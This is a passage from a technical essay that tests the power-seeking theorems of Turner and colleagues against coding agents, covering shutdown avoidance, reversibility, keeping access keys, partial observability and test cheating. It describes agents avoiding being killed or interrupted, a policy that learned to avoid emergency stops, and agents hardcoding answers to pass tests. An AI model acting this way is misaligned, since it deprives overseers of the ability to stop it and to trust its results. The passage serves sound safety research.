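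CoinRun is evidence against treating an agent's goal as a random draw. Training does not specify the value of any particular spot in a level the agent has never seen. If the goal were drawn at random, most draws would assign these spots values with no pattern, and the agent would head somewhere arbitrary. Instead, it went to the end of the level. Training had produced a goal with a pattern, which carried over to new levels in a predictable but unwanted way.

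For a coding agent, a similar mistake might be aiming to make the tests pass by any means, or to imitate the format of a good fix without fixing anything. Whether such a goal favours staying on depends on what the goal is, and can't be determined from the number of unseen states.

The requirement of a high discount rate is easier to meet. At γ = 0.9, a lasting state qualifies for the swap if the agent can reach it within 22 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the limit is 459 steps. A long job with many small commands could take more than 22 steps but would rarely take more than 459.

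#### No way back to a training state

The theorem also assumes that the agent can't reach any training state from its new situation. Krakovna and Kramar call this a significant shift and note that the assumption holds in CoinRun.

For a coding agent trained in containers and deployed in similar ones, whether the assumption holds again depends on how the state is encoded. If the state includes the date or the container's identifier, no training state recurs, and the assumption holds automatically. If the state includes only the files, a container started from a training image returns the agent to a training state, so its situation isn't new and the assumption fails.

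Between these extremes, the agent might work on an unfamiliar repository but still be able to reach some familiar states. The effect depends on which states are familiar. Suppose only R1 is familiar in the ten-state model. Swapping the reward for E with those of the other five lasting states, while leaving R1's reward alone, still gives a share of at least 5/6. The assumption is therefore stricter than necessary.

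But if E is familiar, no usable swaps remain, because all of them change E's reward. E is the state most likely to be familiar, since an agent that closes its session after every training task has been there thousands of times. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for ordinary exits, though an operator who kills the process halfway through a job might put the agent in a state it hasn't seen.

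The argument also has a gap when the agent could have reached the unseen states during training. Suppose an agent always repaired one file in training and never touched another, though it could have. A goal that puts a huge value on rewriting the second file doesn't fit this behavior, because an agent with that goal should have rewritten it. So we can't freely assign high rewards to unseen states. This may not matter in CoinRun, where an agent can't walk from one level into another, but in a container the agent can write almost anything, and training can't cover every result.

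### Whether reassigned values say anything about this agent

Thorstad objects to the whole method of reassigning an agent's values. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut down. Most reassignments of these values would make it stay on, but he calls reassignment "motivationally inert" because the agent acts on the values it has.

Thorstad suggests that the count is relevant only if it is read as a claim about luck, meaning that the agent could easily have had one of the other assignments if its designers had trained it a little differently. He disputes this claim using his own values as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A different upbringing might have changed his values somewhat, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had these two swapped.

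If he could also blackmail or murder her, 18 of the 24 ways to assign his four values would put a crime first, but that wouldn't raise his chance of becoming a criminal to 75%. Thorstad thinks the same reasoning applies to a capable AI system that learns its values from reasonable, if imperfect, training.

Turner's work contains two replies. The simplicity post suggests that one can often, though not always, think of a reassignment as a way a designer could get the reward wrong. The known mistakes don't much resemble random reassignments. Besides the CoinRun agent, Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then kept collecting keys while ignoring the chests. Both agents pursued something that had accompanied the reward in training, whereas a random reassignment would be just as likely to make them pursue something unrelated to it, such as a patch of wall.

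Turner and Tadepalli give a better reply, which is that a training method is useful because developers can use it for different tasks. They speculate that different reward settings would give a trained agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. If so, developers could plausibly produce the reassigned goals by changing the reward settings of the same product.

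This fits coding agents well, since one user asks for report R1, the next asks for version W3, and the same model has to serve both. Thorstad's example of the old lady is a poor comparison for such differences, because the agent really could have been given the other task. But then users' requests can be used to estimate how often each action is right. If 70% of requests need an edit, *write* is the right action in about 70% of sessions, however many possible files there are.

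The reply is much weaker for values that hold across tasks. A user may change which file the agent should repair, but no ordinary request swaps the values of obeying and breaking an access rule. These standing values matter most for worries about shutdown and stolen credentials. Thorstad's objection succeeds in those cases unless someone shows that training often produces errors in these values that resemble a swap.

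### Rewards and goals

Turner later rejected an assumption he had shared with his critics, that a reward function describes what a trained agent wants. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), posted as TurnTrout, he argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that the role of reward is to change the network, not to express how good an outcome is, as a utility function does.

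A simple training method called REINFORCE shows what he means. After the agent takes action a in situation s, training changes the network's weights by

step size × reward × the gradient of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to that action. A large positive reward makes the action a lot more likely next time, and a small one makes it slightly more likely. Turner compares reward to a separate learning rate for each piece of data. Nothing in the formula requires the finished network to represent the reward or to look for more of it. In 2023 he added that the essay was about methods of this family, which adjust the policy directly and don't learn a model of the environment.

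This is a serious problem for the theorems. Suppose an agent never tries version W3 during training. The trained network will be the same whether the reward for W3 is 0 or 1,000, because that number never enters the formula. But the number could change which policy is optimal. Training can therefore produce the same agent from two reward functions that the theorems count separately. It can also produce different agents from one reward function, depending on what the agents happened to try.

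In a follow-up to his essay, Turner denies that coding agents that cheat on tests are a counterexample to it. He distinguishes an agent that hardcodes the expected answers, which has found an unintended solution to its task, from one that searches for whatever input would drive its reward model highest. The distinction is sound, but it matters less for the theorems than for the essay, because the theorems concern how an agent ranks outcomes, not whether it cares about the reward itself. If W1 is an honest repair and W2 contains hardcoded answers, the tests pass in both, so a reward based on them can't rank one above the other. An optimal policy could choose either, and what a trained agent does will depend on which solution it came across and repeated.

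Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorems is less vulnerable to this criticism, because it can treat the whole training process as the decision rule. One then asks how the trained agents change with the reward, instead of making an assumption about their goals. Someone would have to answer that question for each training method.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his post on simplicity, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". By 2024 he no longer endorsed the post because its speculation seemed wrong to him, though he still considered the technical explanations correct. If a reward function doesn't describe what a trained agent is trying to achieve, a result about most reward functions doesn't necessarily hold for most of the agents that training could produce.

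## Undo, restart and the end of a session

The agent in the ten-state model can't undo anything, but real software often allows undo. If the agent can give up write access and take it back freely, *write* loses almost all its advantage, though closing the session remains as unattractive as before.

### Which actions an agent can undo

In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration by a software agent:

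- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the agent already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Sent messages, published packages and leaked secrets fail the last condition. A maintainer can withdraw a package but can't remove the copies people have installed, and an intruder still knows what they read before a leaked key was replaced. Deleting data without a backup fails the first condition.

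According to Git's documentation, users can almost always recover anything they have committed. Changes inside a container are also easy to reverse if someone can start a new container from the same image. However, an agent may be able to drop its own administrator rights but need a person to restore them.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) adds actions that an agent can't undo but can compensate for, such as a mistaken email that it follows with a correction. In an MDP, the correction leads to a new state. An analyst can treat this state as the one before the email only if the two have the same futures and no relevant reward function distinguishes them.

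Irreversible actions look more common when one counts tools than when one counts tool calls. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 agent tools, of which 203 change something, and classed 115 of those 203 as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8% of about a million tool calls as irreversible. Agents may have many irreversible tools and rarely call them. The theorems depend on which tools are available, because an agent's options include actions it never takes.

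Undoing an action often requires preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes both a database and the information needed to rebuild it. Before they act, its tools therefore save whatever a reversal would need. The system deletes these saved copies when the session commits its work, so a reversible change can become permanent at that point.

Other people's later changes can also make an agent's action harder to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a standard Git command undid an agent's commit, but if a colleague had since added another, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead. Restoring a saved copy of a file likewise erased any edits made since.

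The theorems compare how many outcomes each action leaves reachable, so they don't predict a general reluctance to do irreversible things. In the ten-state model, *write* is irreversible but is still the action most often optimal. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot's optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, since that only removes options. Deleting the only copy of a database is similar.

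### How much a reversible step can cost

Proposition 5.5 in Turner and colleagues' paper limits how much POWER can change across a reversible step. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can move both from s to s′ and from s′ back to s, each in one step and with certainty. Then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The proof is short:

1. An agent in s′ can move to s and then do whatever it would have done there. This delays everything by one step, so POWER(s′) ≥ γ × POWER(s).
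2. Therefore POWER(s) − POWER(s′) ≤ (1 − γ) × POWER(s).
3. POWER is at most 1 here, so the difference is at most 1 − γ. The same argument works with s and s′ exchanged.

Each half of the proof uses a move in only one direction, so an agent that gives up a key loses at most 0.01 POWER if it can take the key back in one step. This limit doesn't apply to closing the session, because the agent can't reopen it. In the ten-state model, closing the session lowers long-run POWER from 7/8 to 1/2.

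By the triangle inequality, two states joined by a chain of k reversible steps differ by at most k(1 − γ), which is 0.10 for ten steps at γ = 0.99. Repeating the first step of the proof k times gives a tighter limit, 1 − γ^k. For 100 steps at the same γ, this limit is 0.63, while the triangle inequality gives 1, which doesn't restrict the difference.

The same reasoning applies when the way back is unreliable. Suppose an administrator has a 10% chance of granting a request for access at each step. At γ = 0.99, an agent that gives up its access and then waits to regain it keeps at least 91% of its POWER. If there is also a 20% chance that the administrator refuses permanently, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 73%.

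*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) calls an MDP communicating if an agent can get from any state to any other, and the best long-run average reward is then the same from every state. For discounted agents with rewards between 0 and 1, *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) shows that the best total rewards from any two states differ by at most twice the diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between. POWER multiplies this difference by roughly 1 − γ, so the difference in POWER between states vanishes as γ approaches 1. A farsighted agent in a fully reversible environment therefore has almost no POWER to gain by moving to a different state.

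When an agent can retrace its steps through a maze, neighbouring squares differ in POWER by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, by Proposition 5.5. Edouard Harris computed POWER for such agents at discount rates from 0.01 to 0.99. It was high at every junction for shortsighted agents and concentrated near the centre of the maze for farsighted ones. Harris's animation rescales its colours in each frame, from the lowest POWER in that frame to the highest, so the centre can look much brighter than the squares around it even though its advantage over them is small.

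### Switching freely between reading and writing

If the agent in the ten-state model can also request write access in R and give it up in W, in one step each, then it can reach both reports and all four versions of the file from either state. With independent uniform rewards, long-run POWER is therefore 6/7 at both states, instead of 2/3 at R and 4/5 at W.

*Write* also loses its long-run advantage over *read*, because the agent can still reach the best of the six outcomes after either action. *Exit* still leads to one outcome out of seven and is optimal one time in seven.

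These fractions leave out the new possibility of switching between R and W for ever, which is the agent's best future if both states have very high rewards. Including it raises long-run POWER at R and W to about 0.865 and lowers the chance that *exit* is optimal to about 13.5%.

An agent that discounts at all still has a slight reason to choose *write*. If its best outcome is a version of the file, reading first usually delays that outcome by a step. With γ just below 1, *write* is optimal in about 54% of draws and *read* in about 32%. Even so, choosing the wrong one of the two loses at most one step's reward, in a session where the total can reach 100 at γ = 0.99. Optimality probability doesn't measure the size of an advantage, so it could be the same in a case where the wrong choice is disastrous. A trained agent that makes small mistakes might show no preference.

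### Discount rates and deadlines

In the original model, without switching, the discount rate determines how much passing through R or W counts compared with where the agent ends up. The table gives the probability that each action is optimal when rewards are independent and uniform.

| Discount rate | Exit | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 28% | 55% |
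| Approaching 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% |

According to Turner's post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, no action has an advantage at γ = 0 in any deterministic environment with independent rewards.

When the discount rate is above some threshold, every policy that is optimal with discounting is also optimal in the long run. The threshold depends on the environment and the rewards, and *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) proves an upper limit on it. The threshold can be high even in a tiny model. Suppose the best report is worth 0.90 and the best version of the file 0.89, while R is worth 0 and W is worth 1. *Read* is better in the long run, but a discounting agent prefers it only when γ is above about 0.9901.

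One can choose the discount rate γ for a real agent by treating 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. A rate of 0.99 then corresponds to an average of about 100 steps. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that this may be inaccurate if the ending depends on the agent's state or actions. The end of a coding session usually does, because the agent stops when it has finished the task.

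Many sessions also have a fixed step limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that one can then set γ to 1, and that the agent's objective doesn't extend past the limit. In the ten-state model, a limit of T steps has exactly the same effect as a discount rate of 1 − 1/T. An agent that reads spends one of its T steps in R and the rest with a report, so R gets a weight of 1/T. A ten-step limit therefore gives the odds in the table for γ = 0.9.

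This assumes that the agent collects a reward at every step. If a grader checks the repository only when time runs out, R and W don't count, and two steps are enough to produce the long-run odds of 1 to 2 to 4. Short sessions therefore don't remove the tendency in agents whose reward depends on the final result. A deadline does rule out distant options. A permission that takes 20 steps to obtain is worthless to an agent with 10 steps left, whereas discounting would only make it less valuable.

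Deadlines also make undo less useful. When n steps remain and each gives a reward between 0 and 1, a one-step detour can lower the best achievable average reward by up to 1/n, which is 0.01 with 100 steps left and 0.5 with two. The state must also include the number of steps left, so an agent that undoes an edit gets the old files back but does not return to its earlier state, and Proposition 5.5 no longer strictly applies.

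A context limit caps how much text the model can take in. If the session ends when the context is full, printing a long log brings the end closer than printing a short one, so the agent can keep more options open by using less text. If the software instead shortens the history and continues, the session doesn't end, but the agent loses some of the information it had.

The length of a single uninterrupted run is a poor measure of an agent's horizon, because the user can tell the agent to continue after it stops to ask a question or report back. Anthropic found that the median run, or "turn", in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026.

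### Submitted, killed and restarted

Undo doesn't help an agent that has switched off. Turner's post gives the usual argument against closing a session early, that an active agent can still shut down later. The ten-state model doesn't include the option to shut down later. If the agent could also exit from R and W, then for γ just below 1, closing the session at once would be the only optimal action one time in nine instead of one in seven. In the remaining cases where the closed session is the best outcome, the agent does better by first collecting a high reward in R or W.

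Corollary 6.14 implies that farsighted agents tend to avoid any single terminal state when they can reach other lasting states. Whether this amounts to avoiding shutdown depends on how the session ends.

#### Submitting work

An agent ends the session when it submits its work, but it can leave the repository in many different final states. Suppose the agent can submit any of four versions or leave any of them in an open session, which gives eight lasting states. Swapping each open version with its submitted counterpart shows that neither group has an advantage in the long run. As with the closing records in the Dreamland example, Corollary 6.14 applies to each submitted version but not to submitting in general. Turner uses noughts and crosses in a similar way. Every game ends, but most ways of scoring the final boards give the player a reason not to lose immediately, because a player who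 keeps playing can choose among more endings.

Discounting can even favour ending an episode early. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that when an episode stops as soon as the agent reaches its goal, a discounted reward favours reaching it sooner. Setting γ to 1 removes this preference. A coding agent that discounts and gets a one-off reward for passing the tests would have a reason to submit as soon as they pass.

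#### A killed process

If an operator kills the agent's process, the files remain as they were. Suppose the repository contains version 1 and the agent could still replace it with any of three others. Killing the process makes version 1 permanent, so Corollary 6.14 does predict that the agent will avoid being killed here. Turner and colleagues treat death in Pac-Man the same way. The "game over" state preserves the final screen, but the player can reach thousands of other outcomes only by staying alive.

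If the reward depends only on the files, however, the agent has a reason to avoid the kill only while its work is unfinished. With independent uniform rewards, version 1 is already the best of the four a quarter of the time, and the agent then loses nothing by stopping. It also loses nothing by stopping once it has installed the version it prefers, as long as nobody else will change the files. The corollary doesn't distinguish between an operator who interrupts a half-finished repair and one who kills an idle process an hour later.

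#### A job restarted from a checkpoint

A job that someone will restart isn't in a lasting state, so Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply to it, but the limit for reversible steps does. An interruption that takes 20 steps, including any work the agent has to repeat, lowers POWER by at most 0.18 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999.

A restarted agent has the options it had at the checkpoint only if the restart restores everything that matters. Tools such as CRIU can save and restore a running process, and *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together. But a restart can't unsend an email or, as Zhai and colleagues note, recover the tokens and time the agent has used. Under a fixed budget, the restarted agent therefore has fewer options than it had at the checkpoint. Full restoration is also uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent memory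 and state and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. Even a complete checkpoint has no effect unless someone restarts the job.

#### Shutdown as a reward of zero

Training software often treats the end of an episode differently than the theorems do. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination usually means entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Truncation means time ran out, and the learning algorithm then uses an estimate of the further reward the agent could have received.

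If a closed session always has a reward of 0, its reward can't be swapped with those of other outcomes. Suppose the rewards for the other six outcomes in the ten-state model are drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. In the long run, *exit* is then best only when all six are negative, which happens one time in 64. If the rewards are all positive, *exit* is never best. As with Krakovna and Kramar's one-off reward for shutdown, most of the aversion to exiting then comes from the reward convention rather than the number of options.

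*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports this effect in a trained policy. During training, an expert could trigger an emergency stop. The researchers set the fine-tuning reward to zero throughout, so it gave the policy no reason to avoid being stopped. When they recorded each stop as a termination, the policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. To prevent this, they recorded stops as truncations instead. The update then included the value of the next state, so a stop no longer removed from the update the rewards the policy could have gone on to collect.

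## What the agent does not know and how it chooses

An agent following an optimal policy acts as if it knew everything about its environment. A policy can pair any state with any action, so one of the possible policies pairs a login prompt with the right password. A random key of 20 letters and digits has 62^20, or about 7 × 10^35, possible values. An attacker making a billion guesses a second would need about 10^19 years on average to find the key, while an agent following an optimal policy enters it correctly the first time.

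In the earlier example, an agent still holds an administrator key after moving a database. If its actions include typing any string, an optimal policy can delete the saved key and type it again when needed. Deleting the key therefore reduces POWER very little, and the theorems give almost no reason to keep it. But an agent that can't guess the key would permanently lose access by deleting it. An agent's reason to keep a secret thus comes largely from its ignorance, and the theorems assume there is none. An analyst can restore the reason by removing the key's string from the list of actions, but that requires a judgement about what the agent knows.

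### POWER relative to the policies an agent can find

Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. Anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, they note, but it seems wrong to say that a reader has the power to win. They describe an environment with 10^(10^10) actions, where the agent makes two moves:

- From the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right.
- On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another.
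- On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth.

An agent that experiments at random will soon find both endings on the left and the common one on the right, but it has almost no chance of finding the other two on the right. The right side still has at least as much POWER for most distributions, by Proposition 6.6, because it has three endings and the left has two.

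To describe what a limited agent can do, Turner and colleagues introduce a function called pol. It takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. POWER relative to pol is

POWER_pol(s, γ) = the average of (1 − γ) × V_pol(s′, γ),

where s′ is the state after the agent's next move and V_pol is what the agent earns from there by following that policy. The average covers the reward functions and any chance in the policy or the environment. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

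The appendix follows one agent through three stages of knowledge. With independent uniform rewards, the long-run values are:

| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the middle stage, the agent seeks more POWER relative to pol by going left, although going right seeks more ordinary POWER.

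The same reversal occurs in the ten-state model. Suppose that the agent can find both reports but knows how to produce only some of the four versions of the file, and that it always picks the best outcome it knows how to reach.

| Versions it can produce | POWER_pol at R | POWER_pol at W | Long-run chance that it exits, reads, writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 |
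| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 |

If the agent's knowledge stays fixed, an analyst can delete the outcomes it can't find and apply the theorems to the rest. With one known version, the theorems favour *read* over *write* by at least 2 to 1 in the long run. However, the number of outcomes counted then depends on the agent's skills as well as the repository.

Learning can also raise POWER_pol without changing anything in the environment. If an agent learns from the documentation how to produce a second version, its POWER_pol at W rises from 1/2 to 2/3. However, pol describes the agent's knowledge at one moment, so it can't represent a plan to look something up and then act on the answer. To represent such a plan, the model has to include what the agent believes.

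### Beliefs in place of states

The observations in a partially observable MDP can be random as well as incomplete. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) writes Ω(o | s) for the probability of observation o in state s. The agent can summarise what it has seen in a belief b, which gives a probability to each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

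b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′) × the sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s),

where P gives the chances of moving between states and ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1.

Beliefs can serve as states because they contain everything from the past that helps predict the future, but there are infinitely many of them. Suppose an agent thinks it 50% likely that a machine runs a certain service, and a scan gives the right answer 90% of the time. One positive scan raises the figure to 90%, a second to 98.8% and a third to 99.9%, and each further positive scan produces a new belief. The original theorems require a finite model, so they don't apply. Turner and Tadepalli don't assume a finite environment, but say they don't see how to apply their result to partially observable MDPs with infinitely many states.

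Limiting the number of steps avoids the infinity, because it leaves only finitely many possible sequences of actions and observations. Reassigning rewards among beliefs is a harder problem. Suppose version W1 is worth 1 and W2 is worth 0, so a belief that gives each a 50% chance is worth 1/2. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 1/2 and 0 to the three beliefs "certainly W1", "certainly W2" and "50/50", but only two can come from rewards for actual files, because the 50/50 belief must be worth 1/2. If all six counted, the 50/50 belief would have the highest value in a third of them, whereas rewards for files can never make it strictly the best.

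One can instead leave the rewards on the actual states and ask what the agent can bring about, given what it will see. Each plan then produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers choices among finitely many lotteries, provided its usual conditions about copies hold.

Suppose the coding agent knows how much it values each version of the file but not which edit produces which version. Any edit then produces each of the four versions with probability 1/4, so *write* is worth the average of their rewards. With independent uniform rewards, POWER_pol at W is 1/2. In the long run the agent exits 28% of the time, reads 56% and writes 16%, compared with 14%, 29% and 57% when it knows what each edit does.

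No relabelling can turn these even odds into the certainty of a report, so the theorem favours neither *read* nor *write*. Which action wins more often depends on the orbit. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, *write* beats *read* for four members of the orbit and loses for two. If one state has a reward of −1 and the rest have 0, *read* beats *write* for four members and never loses.

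Now suppose the agent can spend one step in W finding out what each edit does. That step makes no difference in the long run, so POWER at W returns to 4/5 and the agent writes 4/7 of the time. In the long run, an agent that plans to write never does worse by looking first, and usually does better. Gathering information is therefore useful for many goals, but a theorem about optimal policies in fully observed environments can't show this, because an agent following such a policy has nothing to find out.

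### A network as a decision process

Some simulators for training agents to test network security make these choices explicit. In *NASimJax* (2026), the state consists of a matrix and a list. The matrix records which parts of the network can send traffic to each other and what the firewalls allow. The list gives each machine's address, operating system, vulnerable services and processes, whether the agent has discovered it and can reach it, and how much access the agent has. The simulator uses the full state to work out what happens next, but the agent cannot see the full state.

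The agent has six types of action, each aimed at a particular machine. Four are scans for the operating system, processes, services and other machines on the same part of the network. The other two are exploiting a vulnerability and raising the agent's level of access. Every action reduces the agent's reward, but the agent earns a bonus for each machine it discovers and another for each successful increase in access.

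Applying the theorems to the full state would give badly wrong predictions of the agent's behaviour. Scans for operating systems, processes and services reduce the reward, earn no bonus and change nothing in the state as described. An optimal policy that could see the full state would therefore never use them, but a real agent needs them to choose a suitable exploit. The agent is also rewarded directly for gaining access, so when it breaks into more machines here it is pursuing its final goal, which is no evidence that agents with unrelated goals would want access too.

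An earlier simulator, described in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), defines the state as the attacker's current knowledge and position, so a scan that reveals something new changes the state. But if the network is always the same, an optimal policy can skip the scan and use the exploit that works. A trained agent can learn to do the same by memorising the network over many attempts. The environment in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) makes memorising harder by generating new networks with varying numbers of machines, each with only some of the available services and processes. The agent therefore has to investigate a machine before choosing what to do.

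Generating networks at random can also restore a symmetry that individual networks lack. Two machines with different vulnerabilities aren't copies of each other, and an optimal policy would treat them differently. But if the generator treats their positions alike, every possible network is as likely as the same network with the two machines swapped. An agent that hasn't scanned either machine then has the same prospects with both. The theorem about lotteries can therefore apply on average over networks, even though it fails for nearly every individual network.

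Some network models leave out shutdown. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes a simulated network in which a defending agent has 13 commands and usually sees only 52 binary digits that summarise the machines. The simulation has no defined terminal state, so it contains no event in which the defender is switched off. Corollary 6.14 therefore can't show that the defender avoids shutdown.

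### What each way of choosing requires

Real agents lack knowledge and also choose in ways that aren't optimal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with retargetability, the condition that reassigning the values in an agent's goal can switch its choice. Someone still has to show that a given agent meets this condition. Turner and Tadepalli do so for several simple ways of choosing the first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can move in four directions or jump.

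| How the player chooses | Retargetable from *down* to the other actions? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Yes | The other four actions always have a combined chance of 4/5 |
| Always *down* | No | The rewards make no difference |
| By the highest immediate reward | Yes, 4-fold | Swapping the reward for *down* with any other switches the choice |
| By trial and error over 100 rounds | Yes, 4-fold | The learner almost certainly tries the best action at least once |

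The trial-and-error learner mostly repeats the action that has done best so far, but explores in a fraction ε of rounds. Turner and Tadepalli prove that after T rounds it has learned the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T. If it explores in 10% of rounds, this probability is at least about 92% after 100 rounds. So the proof depends on how well the learner explores as well as on the number of available actions.

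The theorem's prediction also depends on what the agent is retargetable over. Suppose every first move except *down* kills the player. A retargetable player that chooses by the immediate reward of each action tends to die, because four of the five actions are fatal. A retargetable player that chooses by final outcomes tends to go down, because most outcomes require it to be alive.

The player also has to know how to reach outcomes that are further away, which is why DQN isn't retargetable away from the first room. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from published results in which DQN scored zero. They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword, and give each item a different positive weight. If the trained player stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their weights makes the player leave to get the sword. The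 swap is hardly needed, though, because they also say the player can finish with both items. Having both is always worth more than having the key alone, so a player that maximises its reward would leave anyway.

For Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games where rewards are rare, they say only that it can probably explore the whole level and is therefore more retargetable. They call their analysis of the game semi-formal and say the proofs run to several pages. A similar analysis of a language-model agent on a cluster would be much harder, since nobody can list the agent's possible outcomes or write down its rule for choosing among them.

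The general theorem requires an agent to choose by expected rewards alone, but a language model may not. It may also respond to the order of the options, the wording of the request or a familiar command. Suppose the coding agent has a habit of reading, which acts like a bonus of 0.5 on the reward for each report. With independent uniform rewards, it reads 87% of the time, writes 10% and exits 3%. If all the rewards lie within 0.5 of each other, it reads no matter how they are reassigned. The agent still responds to its goal when the rewards differ enough, but the theorem's guarantee in favour of *write* no longer holds.

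A tester could show that an actual coding agent is retargetable from *read* to *write* by giving it requests that make it read, changing the desired result from a report to a version of the file, and checking whether it then writes. A positive result would show this for those requests, but it wouldn't show that the agent's other preferences, such as whether to obey an access rule, respond to such changes in the same way.

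### Whether optimal agents are a useful model

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He pointed out that a human brain that was optimal for reproduction would probably contain vast amounts of knowledge at birth, but knowing this doesn't help us predict what people do.

Turner replied that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. He acknowledged that the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every situation, and that nobody uses these algorithms for serious tasks. He also argued that a theory of nearly optimal agents would be harder to develop, so it made sense to study optimal ones first. Physicists similarly start with a simplified model and then add the details that matter.

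Ngo thought the comparison was too generous. He said that almost none of the convergence results apply to neural networks, and that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but was still confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, wouldn't take over the world. He regarded optimal policies of this kind as "a cheat sheet", which is different from skill but happens to resemble it in very simple cases. The policy that types an unknown 20-character key is a good example of such a cheat sheet.

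Turner conceded that a real agent won't always do what is optimal. If some convoluted series of actions made an agent all-powerful, it would be optimal for nearly every agent to perform it, but a real agent might never discover it. But he argued that people can see that most goals offer more reward to an agent that stays on, so an agent smarter than people should be able to see it too. In the same way, he couldn't say how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him checkmate in two moves. Turner also suggested averaging what a particular training algorithm achieves across reward functions, which is close to POWER relative to pol.

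This gives a test for software agents. Typing an unknown key fails the test, because knowing that the right string exists doesn't help the agent find it. An agent can pass by saving a key before logging out, since even a mediocre planner can see that the key might be useful later. The test still assumes that the agent compares plans by what they achieve.

Ngo's remaining objection was to that assumption. The goals an agent learns may differ greatly from the reward functions used to train it. Training might readily produce agents that follow rules and only rarely produce agents that plan towards outcomes. The rule-following agents could score well on almost any reward function without developing the power-seeking tendencies the theorems describe.

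Turner later wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree" about optimal policies, and that the mistake had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were relevant to goals that an agent represents internally and pursues by planning in its own concepts. On that reading, an analyst would have to count the options the agent recognises. For a coding agent, the analyst's model would include asking the maintainer if the agent thinks of that as a way to get a change merged, but would exclude a vulnerability the agent has never considered.

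### The space of plans

In January 2026, Turner argued against a different way of avoiding assumptions about the agent. Zack Davis, who writes about AI risk, had described instrumental convergence as a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had made a fuller version of the argument in 2023. He imagined drawing a random plan from all the plans one could write down, with weights that depend on length, and keeping it only if it would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as running a fast emulation of a human brain. He claimed that carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone, even if the planner had no ill will, because the danger would come from the task itself.

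Turner replied that Bensinger's claim is about most plans that achieve one difficult goal, whereas instrumental convergence is about most goals. Turner called Bensinger's version success-conditioned convergence, and argued that both claims depend on how the agent selects plans. Saying that most successful plans are dangerous requires giving each plan a weight. Choosing weights by length already assumes something about which plans an agent will come up with.

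How often an agent cheats depends heavily on how it weights the available plans. Suppose ten plans would make a failing test pass. One repairs the bug, and the other nine disable the test or fake a pass in different ways. An agent that picks evenly among them cheats 90% of the time. If training on human code has made an agent 50 times as likely to choose the repair as any particular cheat, it cheats about 15% of the time, even though it has the same ten plans.

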